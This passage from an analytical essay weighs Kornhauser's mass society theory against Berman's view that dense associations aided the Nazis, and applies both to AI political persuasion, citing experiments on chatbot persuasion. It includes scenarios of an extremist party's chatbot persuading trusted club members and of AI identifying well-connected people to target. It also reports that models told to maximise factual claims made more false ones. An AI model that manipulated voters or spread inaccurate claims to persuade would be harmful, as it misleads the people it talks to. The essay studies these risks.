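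Kornhauser thought it especially dangerous for a society to lose its groups, but neither study measured whether a county had lost them. Giuliano and Wacziarg conclude that populists thrive where social ties have disintegrated in recent decades, but their index averages two recent years, so it can't measure a decline. Rodríguez-Pose and colleagues measured the loss of jobs and people, but not of groups. Because their index counts associations per head, a county's measured social capital can rise when its young people leave faster than its churches close.

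### Which way the influence runs

Two neighbours with the same age, degree and income may still differ in ways that a survey misses. One chairs the allotment society because she likes people and expects them to keep their word. The other avoids meetings because he assumes that whoever runs them is out for personal gain. The same distrust may lead him to vote for a populist. If so, neither neighbour's vote would change if he joined the society or if it closed.

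The European Social Survey interviews different people each time, so Boeri and colleagues could not track how individuals voted after joining an association. Its question about association work covers the past year, but its question about voting covers the last national election, which might have been three years earlier, so some people may have voted before they joined.

Boeri and colleagues estimated that hidden differences would have to matter at least 1.1 times as much as everything they had adjusted for to remove the gap of 1.55 points entirely. This is somewhat reassuring, because they had adjusted for a long list of factors. But a general suspicion of other people is hard to capture in a questionnaire, and it could plausibly affect both joining and voting.

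Giuliano and Wacziarg tried to address the same problem by using social capital in neighbouring counties to predict a county's own. The link between social capital and Trump's vote became stronger. This settles the matter only if the neighbours' social capital is connected to a county's vote solely through the county's own social capital. That is hard to believe, because neighbouring counties often share employers, television stations and a history of settlement.

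Influence may also run the other way, with populists weakening associations. *Do Populists Erode Civil Society?* (Asutay, Berggren and Bjørnskov, 2026) examines 79 countries from 1970 to 2019. It combines ratings of how populist each party was with the party's share of seats in the lower house, and compares the result with expert ratings of how freely associations could operate and how broadly people took part in them. Both expert ratings fell after right-wing populists gained seats, and the link was strongest where right-wing parties dominated the legislature. For left-wing populists, the average links were small and mostly indistinguishable from zero, although associations had less freedom where the left strongly dominated the legislature. Independent courts and other institutions able to block a government reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

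Asutay and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and checked whether the declines came after the populists' gains, so the results are less likely to reflect only lasting differences between countries. Some other change, such as a wave of public anger, could still have both helped the populists and hurt associations. Ivanov (2025), in *Do Populists in Power or the Economy Impact Civic Culture?*, also found that the longer populists hold office, the more tightly they control civil society organisations. Associations in such a country might keep their members but lose the independence that Kornhauser required.

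Pressure from populist governments cannot easily explain the gap among individuals in Europe, because Boeri and colleagues compared people living under the same government in the same year. Such pressure is a much bigger problem for comparisons between countries, since a decade of populist government may be the reason a country has few active associations. Anyone ranking countries by exposure would then mistake a result of populism for its cause, unless the figures on civic life came from before the populists gained ground.

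### When meeting places close

Café closures are closer to an experiment. When an owner retires without a successor, everyone who used the café loses a meeting place, whatever their politics. But cafés also close because their town is in decline, and that decline may affect votes by itself.

The largest of these studies, Subtil's *Quand les bars-tabacs ferment* (2026), concerns *bars-tabacs*, French cafés that also sell tobacco. Subtil used the national lottery's records of its terminals to trace 18,000 closures between 2002 and 2022. For each commune (the smallest French municipality) that had lost more than half of its bars and other social venues, he estimated how it would have voted without those losses, using its earlier election results and trends elsewhere.

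At the first election after the closures, the far-right vote had hardly changed. In parliamentary elections it was 0.23 points higher after five years, 0.67 after ten and 1.28 after twenty. The effect was much stronger in the countryside, where the bar is often the only place to meet. In 22 per cent of cases, the commune had no restaurant, hall, library or sports facility left a year after its bar closed.

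Subtil also found that where bars opened and stayed open, the far-right vote was 0.2 points lower at the first election and 1.25 points lower after twenty years. This fits Kornhauser's theory, although a bar may open because a village is already recovering.

Subtil's most useful result for the question about AI is that closures raised the far-right vote less in communes with more associations. Kornhauser's theory predicts this, because it expects the same shock to do less harm where people have other groups. Subtil reports the direction of this result but not its size. He also found that closures led more associations to dissolve, which weakens the protection they provide.

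Subtil ran the same analysis on bakeries to check whether meeting places mattered, and not just shops. Communes that lost a bakery were already moving to the far right, so he treats the loss as a symptom of decline. Carstens, in *Fresh Bread and the Geography of Discontent*, found that bakery closures were associated with a higher far-right vote, particularly in rural areas that depend on jobs elsewhere. Earlier decline may explain this, or the closure of any shop in a small village may help the far right, whether or not people used to talk there. Subtil describes the bar closures as a marker and accelerator of weakening local networks more than a direct cause.

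British pubs provide a similar case. *Drinking Alone* (Bolet, 2021) combined records of pub closures in England and Wales with a survey of about 21,000 people between 2013 and 2016. People in districts where more "community pubs" had closed were more likely to support the UK Independence Party (UKIP), then the main radical right party. These pubs were outside the high street, in poorer areas, and either independent or owned by the cheap chain Wetherspoon. Closures of city-centre pubs, gastropubs and other chain pubs had no clear link with UKIP support.

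Bolet puts the effect on UKIP's support at 4.3 percentage points, but she measured closures as a proportion of all the pubs in a district, so this is not the effect of losing one pub. Once she adjusted for other features of the district, the estimate was less than twice its standard error, which falls short of the usual test for ruling out chance. Although the survey returned to the same people each year, she compared people within the same region and did not track changes in each person's views.

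Bolet cites Kornhauser as one source of the idea that isolation helps the radical right, but she doubts that isolation is enough, because an isolated person could just as easily support the radical left or not vote. She argues that white working-class customers also take the closure of a community pub as a sign that their way of life is losing its standing. The effect was concentrated among white British people and those in routine jobs, as this argument predicts. It was also stronger in poorer districts, but not in those with more immigration. These results fit Dahrendorf's criticism of mass society theory, that the people at risk are those losing their place in society, at least as well as they fit Kornhauser's theory.

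French school closures raise the same doubt. Fernandes and Tavares (2026) compared municipalities that lost their only school between 1995 and 2022 with others that did not. In presidential elections, a closure raised the far-right vote by 0.53 points and the left's by 0.97. The far right gained where voters already had little trust in the mainstream parties. A closure removes a place where parents meet, but it also removes a public service, which gives people an obvious complaint against the government. The left's larger gain suggests that such a loss makes people angry but doesn't determine whom they turn to.

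Subtil's analysis of 2.19 million speeches in the French parliament helps explain which party gains when bars close. The National Rally, France's main far-right party, mentioned bars and tobacconists less often than the Socialists did, but when it did, it talked about abandonment and lost community far more than about tax and regulation. The effect of closures on votes was also stronger after 2012, when Marine Le Pen made the decline of small places a party theme. Bar closures may leave people available, in Kornhauser's sense, but a party still has to give them a reason to vote for it.

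In the Economics Observatory's *Will the state of the high street have political consequences*, Stephane Wolton reviews research by himself and others on what British areas lose when shops close. UKIP gained in local elections when an area lost independent shops, cafés and pubs, but not when it lost chain stores. The number of independent shops had little effect on how far residents trusted their neighbours, but areas with more of these shops had more people taking part in local clubs and organisations. This favours Kornhauser's emphasis on groups over explanations based on general trust, although clubs and shops could both be busy because a town is doing well.

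But a pub has no members, so it is not an intermediate group in the full sense. None of these studies examines a union branch closing or a parish merging with another, which would come closer to Kornhauser's argument.

### From populist votes to AI persuasion

Even if membership caused the whole European gap in populist voting between members and non-members, it would make only a small difference between countries. If 10 per cent of adults were active in associations in one country and 40 per cent in another, a gap of 2.5 points would make the populist vote differ by three-quarters of a point. The difference could be larger if active groups also protect people who never attend them, as the results for American counties and French communes suggest. It could be smaller if the people who join were already unlikely to vote populist. The evidence supports a modest protective link between civic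 life and votes, but how much of it is causal remains uncertain.

Applied to AI, Kornhauser's theory predicts that the same persuasion will have less effect on people with more group ties. Most of these studies instead measured whether such people vote populist less often. Group members could be less populist on average and still shift as far as everyone else after talking to a chatbot.

Boeri and colleagues came close to testing this. They collected political leaders' tweets, which also let leaders reach people directly. The populist vote was higher where populists sent a larger share of the tweets, and the gap between members and non-members stayed about the same. But they did not test whether members responded less to the tweets. Subtil's finding about associations is the right kind of evidence, except that the shock was a bar closing rather than a persuasive message.

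Voting also requires much less of people than the extremist mobilisation that worried Kornhauser. Associations may help more than hinder movements that want their supporters to march, give money or organise. Giuliano and Wacziarg acknowledge that in interwar Germany the Nazi party recruited better in towns with more associations.

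## The view that dense associations help extremists when institutions are weak

The Nazis' success in towns with many associations is a serious problem for mass society theory, because the fall of Germany's democratic Weimar Republic in 1933 was one of the main events the theory was meant to explain.

### How the Nazis used Germany's clubs

The political scientist Sheri Berman (1997) argued in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* that Germany's flourishing clubs and associations helped to destroy the republic.

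Berman starts with Germany's liberal parties, which before the First World War were informal circles of local notables who did little between elections. Middle-class Protestants who wanted a say in public life found more to do in patriotic leagues, sports clubs and reading societies. After the war, inflation and then a harsh stabilisation turned the middle classes against the parties that claimed to represent them. In 1924 the two main liberal parties won only about 15 per cent of the vote between them, and by 1928 small splinter parties were outpolling the traditional parties of the centre. Meanwhile, people again turned to clubs, whose membership grew. Berman reads this growth as a bad sign, since people joined partly because politics had failed them.

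Many of these clubs were *segmented associations*, which divide people along the same lines as politics. Socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants had separate choral societies and bird-watching clubs. Within the Protestant middle class, though, some organisations brought different kinds of people together. The Stahlhelm, a veterans' association with at least half a million members at its peak, recruited from several classes and regions and gave members a real say in running it. It also drew their loyalty away from the established parties, and its aims included rearmament and new territory.

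In 1926 the Nazi party began to turn from urban workers towards the middle classes, farmers and people who did not vote. It won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and was Germany's largest party four years later. Berman shows that it sought out "joiners", people who belonged to several clubs and had lost patience with the older parties. They knew how to run a meeting and whom to ask for help. They could also tell the party what people in each group feared, and the party adjusted its appeals to match.

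The historian Rudy Koshar traced such people in the university town of Marburg, and Berman relies heavily on his figures. Before the September 1930 election, at least 46 Nazi party members there had 73 memberships in other local groups. By the end of January 1933, Koshar could identify 200 members with 375 such ties, and one in four of the town's voluntary groups had at least one Nazi in it.

The party also took over whole organisations. The Reichslandbund, a farmers' league, had 5.6 million members by the end of the 1920s. In 1930 Walther Darré, who ran Nazi farm policy, set out to win it "from within". His people took junior posts and then leading ones, until a Nazi was one of the league's four presidents. In 1932 the league endorsed the party. This is a problem for Kornhauser's requirement that groups be independent of the elite, because the league was independent of the Nazis until they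 captured it. Anyone surveying German associations in 1928 would have counted it as a protection.

### Clubs and party membership in 229 towns

Berman worked mainly from historians' studies of particular places. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) tested the argument statistically in *Bowling for Fascism*. They used city directories from the 1920s to count 22,127 associations in 229 German towns and cities, excluding political and religious ones. Choirs and clubs for sports, gymnastics and animal breeding made up more than 45 per cent of the total, and military associations another 13.5 per cent. The researchers divided each town's total by its population, then matched the towns to a random sample of Nazi membership cards, which gave them 9,169 people who had joined between 1925 and January 1933.

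In towns with more associations per head than the median, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the Nazi party, compared with 28 per 1,000 in the other towns, a difference of 27 per cent before adjusting for other differences between the towns. Catholics and manual workers were less likely to join the party and also formed fewer such associations, so Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for their numbers and for the size of the town. After this adjustment, towns with one standard deviation more associations per head (roughly the distance of a typical town from the average) had at least 15 per cent faster entry into the party. When they compared towns only with others in the same German state, the estimate fell by about half and was only marginally significant.

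Satyanath and colleagues repeated the analysis with a "civic" group that included clubs for chess players, hikers, gardeners and rabbit breeders but no military clubs, choirs or gymnasts. People still joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more of these clubs, so veterans' associations full of nationalists cannot alone explain the result.

Towns with many clubs might also have shared some other trait that drew people to Hitler. Satyanath and colleagues therefore used an *instrument*, a measure that predicts how many clubs a town had in the 1920s but should have no other connection with Nazi recruitment. They combined the number of gymnastics club members in each town in 1863 with the number of singers it sent to a festival in Nuremberg in 1861. German clubs tended to last, so towns with many gymnasts and singers in the 1860s still had more clubs sixty years later. The early clubs were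 mostly liberal, and towns where they had flourished did not vote more for nationalist or xenophobic parties between 1890 and 1912. When Satyanath and colleagues used only the differences in club density that the 1860s figures predicted, the link with joining the Nazi Party was two to four times as strong.

This makes a causal explanation more likely but doesn't prove it. The 1860s figures cover only about 150 of the towns, and the result within states could easily be due to chance. A town with many gymnasts in 1863 might also have had a larger and more confident middle class ever since, which could have affected Nazi recruitment in other ways.

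Satyanath and colleagues also followed each town over time and found that a given number of existing Nazis brought in more new members where there were more clubs. Because they tracked the same towns, lasting differences between towns, such as an old tradition of anti-Semitism, cannot explain this result. Between 1925 and 1928, one standard deviation more clubs added about 18 percentage points to the annual growth of party membership, which averaged 34 per cent. From 1929 it added about 6 points to average growth of 63 per cent. The smaller later effect makes sense if clubs were a way of meeting Nazis, since few Germans knew one in 1926, but by 1932 most people probably had a cousin or a neighbour in the party.

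Individual cases show how this worked. Emil Wissner, a Marburg salesman, had belonged to two gymnastics clubs since 1904. He joined the Nazi party in 1929 and used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members for it. Another recruit recalled that he stopped thinking of the party as a group of criminals when he learned that a quiet colleague he respected was a local Nazi leader. Satyanath and colleagues also cite the sociologist Helmut Anheier, who studied Nazis living in places where the party had no branch. Those with four or more ties to civic groups were 18 times as likely to found a branch as those with none.

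The political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished "bridging" groups, which bring different kinds of people together, from "bonding" groups, which reinforce existing divisions. Satyanath and colleagues counted a chess club as bridging, because anyone who liked chess could join, and a gentlemen's club for landowners and the newly rich as bonding. Both kinds predicted faster entry into the Nazi Party, which matters for the dispute with Kornhauser. An increase of one standard deviation in bridging clubs was associated with entry 0.17 standard deviations faster, and the figure for bonding clubs was 0.29. In most versions of the analysis, the difference was small enough to be chance.

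The second result is an exception for states with stable governments. Germany was a federation, and some of its states were far more stable than others. Satyanath and colleagues rated each state's stability by how long its longest-serving government and its longest-serving party had held office, and by how much of the time a party from the main pro-democratic coalition had governed. They analysed Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns. In the unstable states outside Prussia, a one standard deviation increase in associations went with a rate of joining the Nazi Party that was 0.44 standard deviations higher. In the stable states outside Prussia, the estimated link was almost exactly zero. Prussia was also stable, and the link there was weak enough to be due to chance.

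Prussia's history suggests two explanations for the exception. Democratic parties governed it from 1919 to 1932, helped by a rule that opponents could not bring down one government without forming another. This may have given citizens more reason to trust democracy and made club members less interested in what a Nazi acquaintance told them. The interior ministry also banned demonstrations and party uniforms, and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking, so the police may have made the acquaintance's work harder. The stability ratings cannot separate these explanations, and the zero estimate comes from only 48 towns.

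### Italy and the radio

Italy partly supports the same argument. In *The Civic Foundations of Fascism* (2024), an interview with Jonathan Gordon-Farleigh, the sociologist Dylan Riley points out that fascism was concentrated in the north and centre, the regions that Putnam had praised for their long civic tradition. The early fascist party there drew on a network of formerly socialist co-operatives. Riley also points out that Arendt's theory never explains how isolated people could form a mass party with branches, officers and dues.

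Riley's own explanation is that associations grew quickly, but the Italian middle class never persuaded the rest of the country that its interests were also theirs. Active citizens therefore had plenty of organisations but no party system that they thought represented them. However, Satyanath and colleagues mention a study of Italy in which Spencer Wellhofer found that civic society had held fascism back, though only in certain elections.

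The Nazis and their opponents could also reach people by radio, without going through clubs. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. While the Weimar government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. This reversed before the last competitive election, when the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and radio then helped the party enrol members. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

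These findings count against any version of the rival view in which clubs were the only way to influence German opinion. They also suggest that the same technology can protect a democracy or help destroy it, depending on who controls it.

### Four replies on Kornhauser's behalf

Kornhauser's defenders can argue that he wanted independent groups whose memberships cut across social divisions, and that German clubs such as Protestant choirs with no socialist members did not meet this standard. But bridging clubs, which were open to everyone, were also associated with faster Nazi recruitment, which weakens this defense.

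This does not fully rebut the reply. Satyanath and colleagues classified clubs by type because the directories did not record who belonged. A chess club open to everyone may still have had only middle-class Protestant members, as Berman's separate bird-watching clubs suggest. The number of clubs per head may also partly measure segmentation. A town with separate choirs for workers, civil servants and shopkeepers is counted as having three clubs, but would have only one if all its singers belonged to the same choir.

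German workers and Catholics are a bigger problem for the reply. Their clubs were at least as segmented as anyone's, and the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party organised so much of their supporters' social lives that historians describe the two groups as separate subcultures. Yet both groups were less likely than other Germans to vote Nazi. If segmentation alone made people easy to recruit, they should have been among the first the Nazis recruited. Berman attributes their lower Nazi vote to the effective parties connected to their clubs, which the Protestant middle class lacked. She still holds the two parties partly responsible for the republic's collapse, because they deepened the divisions in German society.

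Riley objects more generally to sorting civil society into good and bad kinds, because he thinks it reduces the theory to saying that democratic organisations produce democratic organisations. This is fair if a defender decides that the chess clubs were bad only after finding Nazis among their members, but it would not apply to someone who measured beforehand how mixed each club's membership was.

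Satyanath and colleagues also found that the Nazis won a larger share of the vote in towns with more associations. This addresses a second reply, that joining a party is not the same as voting for it. Kornhauser's own evidence was mostly about votes, and a party of 850,000 members could not have won power on their votes alone. One standard deviation more associations went with an extra 0.9 percentage points for the Nazis in 1928, when they averaged 3.4 per cent in these towns. It went with an extra 1.4 points in 1930, when they averaged 18.4 per cent, and again in March 1933, when they averaged 40 per cent.

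So the reply is wrong about the party's early years and largely right about 1933. Clubs help explain how a tiny party found its first activists, but very little of why two in five voters later supported it. Many of those voters could have been the unattached people Kornhauser had in mind, but comparing towns cannot show whether they were.

Timing may also matter. Satyanath and colleagues cite two historians of the Black Forest region, Oded Heilbronner and Matthias Schmidt, who concluded that the weakening of local clubs after 1930 gave the Nazis their opportunity. This fits Kornhauser's emphasis on the sudden loss of groups. The conclusion can't be tested with the figures for the 229 towns, which include only one count of clubs per town.

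The third reply is the most serious, because the question about AI concerns countries and the German evidence concerns towns. All 229 towns belonged to the same republic and went through the same national crises. Comparing them can show where in Germany the Nazis recruited most easily, but not whether Germany would have been safer with fewer clubs or why its democracy fell when others survived.

In *Civil Society, Party Institutionalization, and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Period*, Cornell, Møller and colleagues (2016) compared countries across every period of democracy between the wars. They used ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a project that asks experts to score past and present political systems. Democracies with a vibrant civil society generally lasted longer, whether or not they had well-established parties, which contradicts Berman. A later study, *Democratic Legacies,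 the Associational Landscape, and Democratic Survival*, reports that the link remains after adjusting for several structural and institutional differences between countries.

These results favour Kornhauser, but they have weaknesses. The experts knew which democracies had collapsed, and this may have affected how healthy they judged those countries' associations to be. Stable democracy may also have helped associations, just as populists in office appear to weaken them today. Satyanath and colleagues knew of no data for systematically comparing how many associations each country had in those years.

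The two sets of findings are compatible, because associations might strengthen most democracies and also help an extremist party grow faster in one that is already failing. Germany would then be an exception that needs explaining, and Kornhauser's theory could still be the better guide to an average country.

Reiter (2009), in *Civil Society and Democracy*, argues that Berman misinterpreted how Germans organised in the Weimar Republic and so gave the state too much of the credit or blame. Reiter would judge a civil society by its internal diversity and by how democratically its organisations represent people and make decisions. The Stahlhelm is an awkward case for this standard because, if Berman describes it correctly, it was fairly diverse and democratic inside but still helped to undermine the republic. The finding about stable states also suggests that government mattered, although it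 comes from a small part of Germany.

### Parties and governments decide what associations do

Berman calls associations a "politically neutral multiplier", which strengthens whatever is already happening. She does not conclude that they are bad for democracy. Active associations support the existing order when parties and governments can take up and act on people's grievances, but otherwise they become an alternative to politics and eventually a base from which to attack it.

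Suppose a town's only factory closes. If the local member of parliament can get a retraining scheme through, the union and the chamber of commerce spend the next year arguing about who runs it. If parliament has been deadlocked for two years, the same organisations still meet, but their members have nobody useful to lobby, and someone who proposes getting rid of parliament can reach them through those meetings.

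Much of this fits Kornhauser's theory, since he also thought that groups protect people by acting on grievances. But in his theory strong groups come first and make a country's politics stable, while Berman follows the political scientist Samuel Huntington in putting institutions first. Huntington argued that a country with a politically active public and weak political institutions tends towards disorder, and that more activity makes the disorder worse.

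The two positions lead to different advice. In 1997 Berman warned that more bird-watching and league bowling would do little for American democracy unless its political institutions also recovered. Her 2021 essay, *Revisiting "Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic"*, puts more weight on segmentation. She compares the United States with Weimar because Republicans and Democrats increasingly differ in race, religion and region and seldom meet, though she considers the United States less divided. She urges philanthropists to support associations that bring the two groups together.

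This is close to Kornhauser's own case for cross-cutting membership, which narrows the disagreement between the two sides. But the bridging clubs of the 1920s give reason to doubt that cross-cutting membership would help if nothing else changed. A hiking club with both Republican and Democratic members could help them become friends, but if they also agreed that Congress was useless, an extremist could use the club to recruit from both parties.

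Livingston and Miller (2024), in *Considering the Assumptions of the Technocentric Model of Democratic Flourishing and Decay*, apply similar reasoning to social media. They think the common explanation, that algorithms harm democracy by feeding people extreme content and radicalising them one at a time, rests on weak psychology. A well-known experiment published in 2010 seemed to show that correcting conservatives' false beliefs about the Iraq War made them hold those beliefs more firmly, but the effect vanished when other researchers used a simpler correction. Studies also disagree about whether people mostly see news that fits their views, and one found that hostility between parties grew most among Americans least likely to use the internet.

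Livingston and Miller look at political parties instead. They draw on the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt's idea that a conservative party with rich backers is at a disadvantage in elections because most voters are not rich, so it relies on outside allies, or "surrogate organizations", to mobilise people over identity and religion. In the United States these have included evangelical churches and the National Rifle Association. Such allies can pull a party towards extremism if it is too weak to keep them in check. Livingston and Miller argue that online networks such as the QAnon conspiracy movement are even harder to control because they have few formal roles or rules.

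Berman argues that clubs in Weimar filled a space that weak parties had left. Livingston and Miller add a case in which a party invites organisations in and then loses control of them. In both cases, how much damage an organisation does depends on the party it deals with.

Livingston and Miller's doubts about psychology apply less well to AI, because they concern what people happen to see in a social media feed. Experiments such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measure what a conversation does to people's views and actions, so they don't depend on the theories that Livingston and Miller criticise. Their warning against adding up persuaded individuals and calling the total a threat to democracy still applies, because ten thousand newly persuaded people may strengthen a moderate party, an extremist one or neither.

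### The rival prediction about AI

Of these writers, only Livingston and Miller wrote about digital technology, so the rival prediction also has to be reconstructed. Its central idea is that AI persuasion does most harm when trusted people pass it on.

A chatbot might talk to 10,000 people in one town about a factory closure and win over 100 of them. If they are isolated, a movement gains 100 supporters who don't know one another. If each belongs to a club and persuades two fellow members, the movement gains 300 supporters who already have somewhere to meet and somebody who can keep accounts. The extra 200 have heard the argument only from a friend and may not know that it began with a chatbot.

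Pellam, the imaginary pluralist country with active unions and churches, looked safe on Kornhauser's theory. Suppose that three of its governments fall within eighteen months, so the promised retraining fund for textile workers never arrives. The treasurer of a mill-town choir, whom everybody trusts with money, has spent several weeks discussing the closures with a chatbot run by an extremist party. She repeats its argument at rehearsal in her own words. Two of the altos take it to the parents' association they run, and by the end of the month the party has a local branch. In Marland, where few people belong to associations, the same chatbot persuades as many people, but most of them have nobody to pass its argument on to.

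As with Kornhauser's theory, a simple formula makes the prediction clearer. Let *A* again be the amount of AI persuasion. Let *D* be civic density, *S* how far associations are segmented, and *Q* how well parties and governments deal with grievances, each running from 0 to 1. Berman's version of the prediction is then:

- extra extremist mobilisation is proportional to *A* × *D* × *S* × (1 − *Q*)

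Satyanath and colleagues' results suggest a version without *S*, since open clubs also helped the Nazis. The table compares Berman's version with Kornhauser's for four countries with open elites (*C* = 0.9). For all four, it sets *A* at 1, *S* at 0.8, and availability at 1 − *D*.

| | Kornhauser | Rival view |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense groups, bad government** (*D* = 0.8, *Q* = 0.2) | 0.18 | 0.51 |
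| **Dense groups, good government** (*D* = 0.8, *Q* = 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| **Thin groups, bad government** (*D* = 0.2, *Q* = 0.2) | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| **Thin groups, good government** (*D* = 0.2, *Q* = 0.9) | 0.72 | 0.02 |

The numbers are invented, and only the ranking within each column is meaningful. On the rival view, the most exposed countries have dense, segmented associations and bad government, while on Kornhauser's they have few associations, however well they are governed. The table is a little unfair to Kornhauser, because he did not expect segmented groups to protect people as well as mixed ones. Counting segmented groups at less than full value would raise his first two figures.

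The two theories' predictions differ most for badly governed countries. Where government is good, the rival view predicts little extremist mobilisation however dense the associations are, so a study of only stable, well-run democracies could do little to support it. The clearest test would compare countries or regions with similarly poor governments but very different numbers of associations.

AI might also make the Nazi method easier to use. The party needed joiners to tell it what worried people in each group, and it had to find those joiners one by one. A campaign can now collect similar information from thousands of private conversations. It could also use those conversations to identify people who sit on several committees, and concentrate on persuading them. If the best-connected people matter as much as Anheier's figures suggest, a chatbot that persuades almost no one could still do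 a lot of harm if the few people it does persuade include some club secretaries. An experiment that reports only the average effect on participants would not show this.

The weakest point in the rival prediction is that networks also spread corrections. The shop steward who knows the industry's figures is a trusted member too, and she may speak before the treasurer does. Berman would answer that the steward wins the argument if she can point to a retraining fund and loses it if she can't. That is plausible, but the Weimar evidence doesn't test it directly, because nobody recorded the arguments that Nazis lost in choirs and other associations.

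The evidence also comes from cases like that of Emil Wissner, who believed in the cause and spent years of evenings with the men he recruited. Someone who changed his mind after twenty minutes with a chatbot may not care enough to raise the subject at his gymnastics club. If he does, and the others learn that he got the idea from a chatbot, they may trust him less.

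## Whether AI persuades isolated people more, and whether it reaches them

Kornhauser's theory and the rival view both depend on chatbots being able to change people's minds. Researchers have mostly tested this on paid volunteers who agree to discuss a political question by text, and in that setting chatbots do change minds. It is much less clear whether isolated people change their minds more than others do, and whether a persuasive chatbot would reach them at all.

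### How far one conversation moves opinion

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political positions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion about nine points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6 points for a 200-word message it wrote.

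The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values moved opinion by less than 8.3 points, as did those told to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Opinion moved most under the instructions that produced the highest *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

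The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds.

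These results weaken one argument for Kornhauser's prediction, namely that a chatbot's imitation of fellowship will attract people with few ties. Giving the models personal information about participants added only about 0.4 points. But isolated people may respond to personal attention more than the average participant did. The models also had fairly little information, only what each participant had written about the issue and, in some versions, nine details such as age, party and trust in AI. A chatbot that had talked to someone every evening for a year would have far more.

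*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and a partly different team, compared AI with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy before and after a text conversation, without being told whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

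| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost to AI, apparently because they could not type fast enough. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

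Participants were poor at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied barely depended on how many of the persuader's claims were false. It would therefore help to belong to a union or church where someone else can check a claim.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually ten months after the conversation. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

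In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, AI raised 21 pence more per person and professional canvassers raised 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. AI can evidently prompt an immediate action, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is far easier than travelling to a rally.

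In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates during three elections. In the United States in 2024, participants were about 3 points more likely to choose Kamala Harris if their chatbot had supported her rather than Donald Trump, and about 2 points more likely to choose Trump if it had supported him. The effects were larger in the 2025 elections, at 8 points for Mark Carney and 10 for Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and 9 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6 for Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

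Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, which is closer than opinion to Kornhauser's main concern, mobilisation. American supporters of each candidate put their chances of voting about 2 points higher after talking to a chatbot that backed their candidate than after talking to one that backed the opponent. The difference was 4 to 5 points among those who had not already been certain to vote. In Canada there was no clear effect on average, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters showed one. The evidence on mobilisation is therefore weaker than the evidence on opinion, and it consists of stated intentions.

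### Who changes their mind most

These averages do not show whether isolated people are easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two clearly did. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly hostile to the policy and 3.7 among those fairly favourable, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their support. It was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

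AI's lead over human persuaders is different from how far AI moves people. Suppose AI moves isolated people by 20 points and a canvasser moves them by 14, while AI moves active union members by 10 and a canvasser moves them by 4. Isolation makes no difference to AI's lead, which is six points in both groups, but AI moves the isolated people twice as far. Kornhauser's theory is about how far each group moves, so a characteristic that had no effect on AI's lead could still matter a great deal.

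The result for knowledge is still suggestive, because groups are supposed to protect people partly by informing them. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it should be less able to sway a textile worker about a mill closure when her union has already explained the reasons for it. But she may know no more than anyone else about a trade treaty or a plan to legalise drugs, and on those issues her union would give her little protection. A study that found AI equally persuasive with members and non-members on a randomly chosen issue could therefore miss a large difference on the issues that the members' groups deal with.

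The nine personal details that Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models do not help show whether AI persuades isolated people more, because none concerned memberships, friends or how often people discuss politics.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to testing the effect of isolation by measuring personality. They had 770 Italians talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. The people who reported changing their opinions most tended to trust AI more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard.

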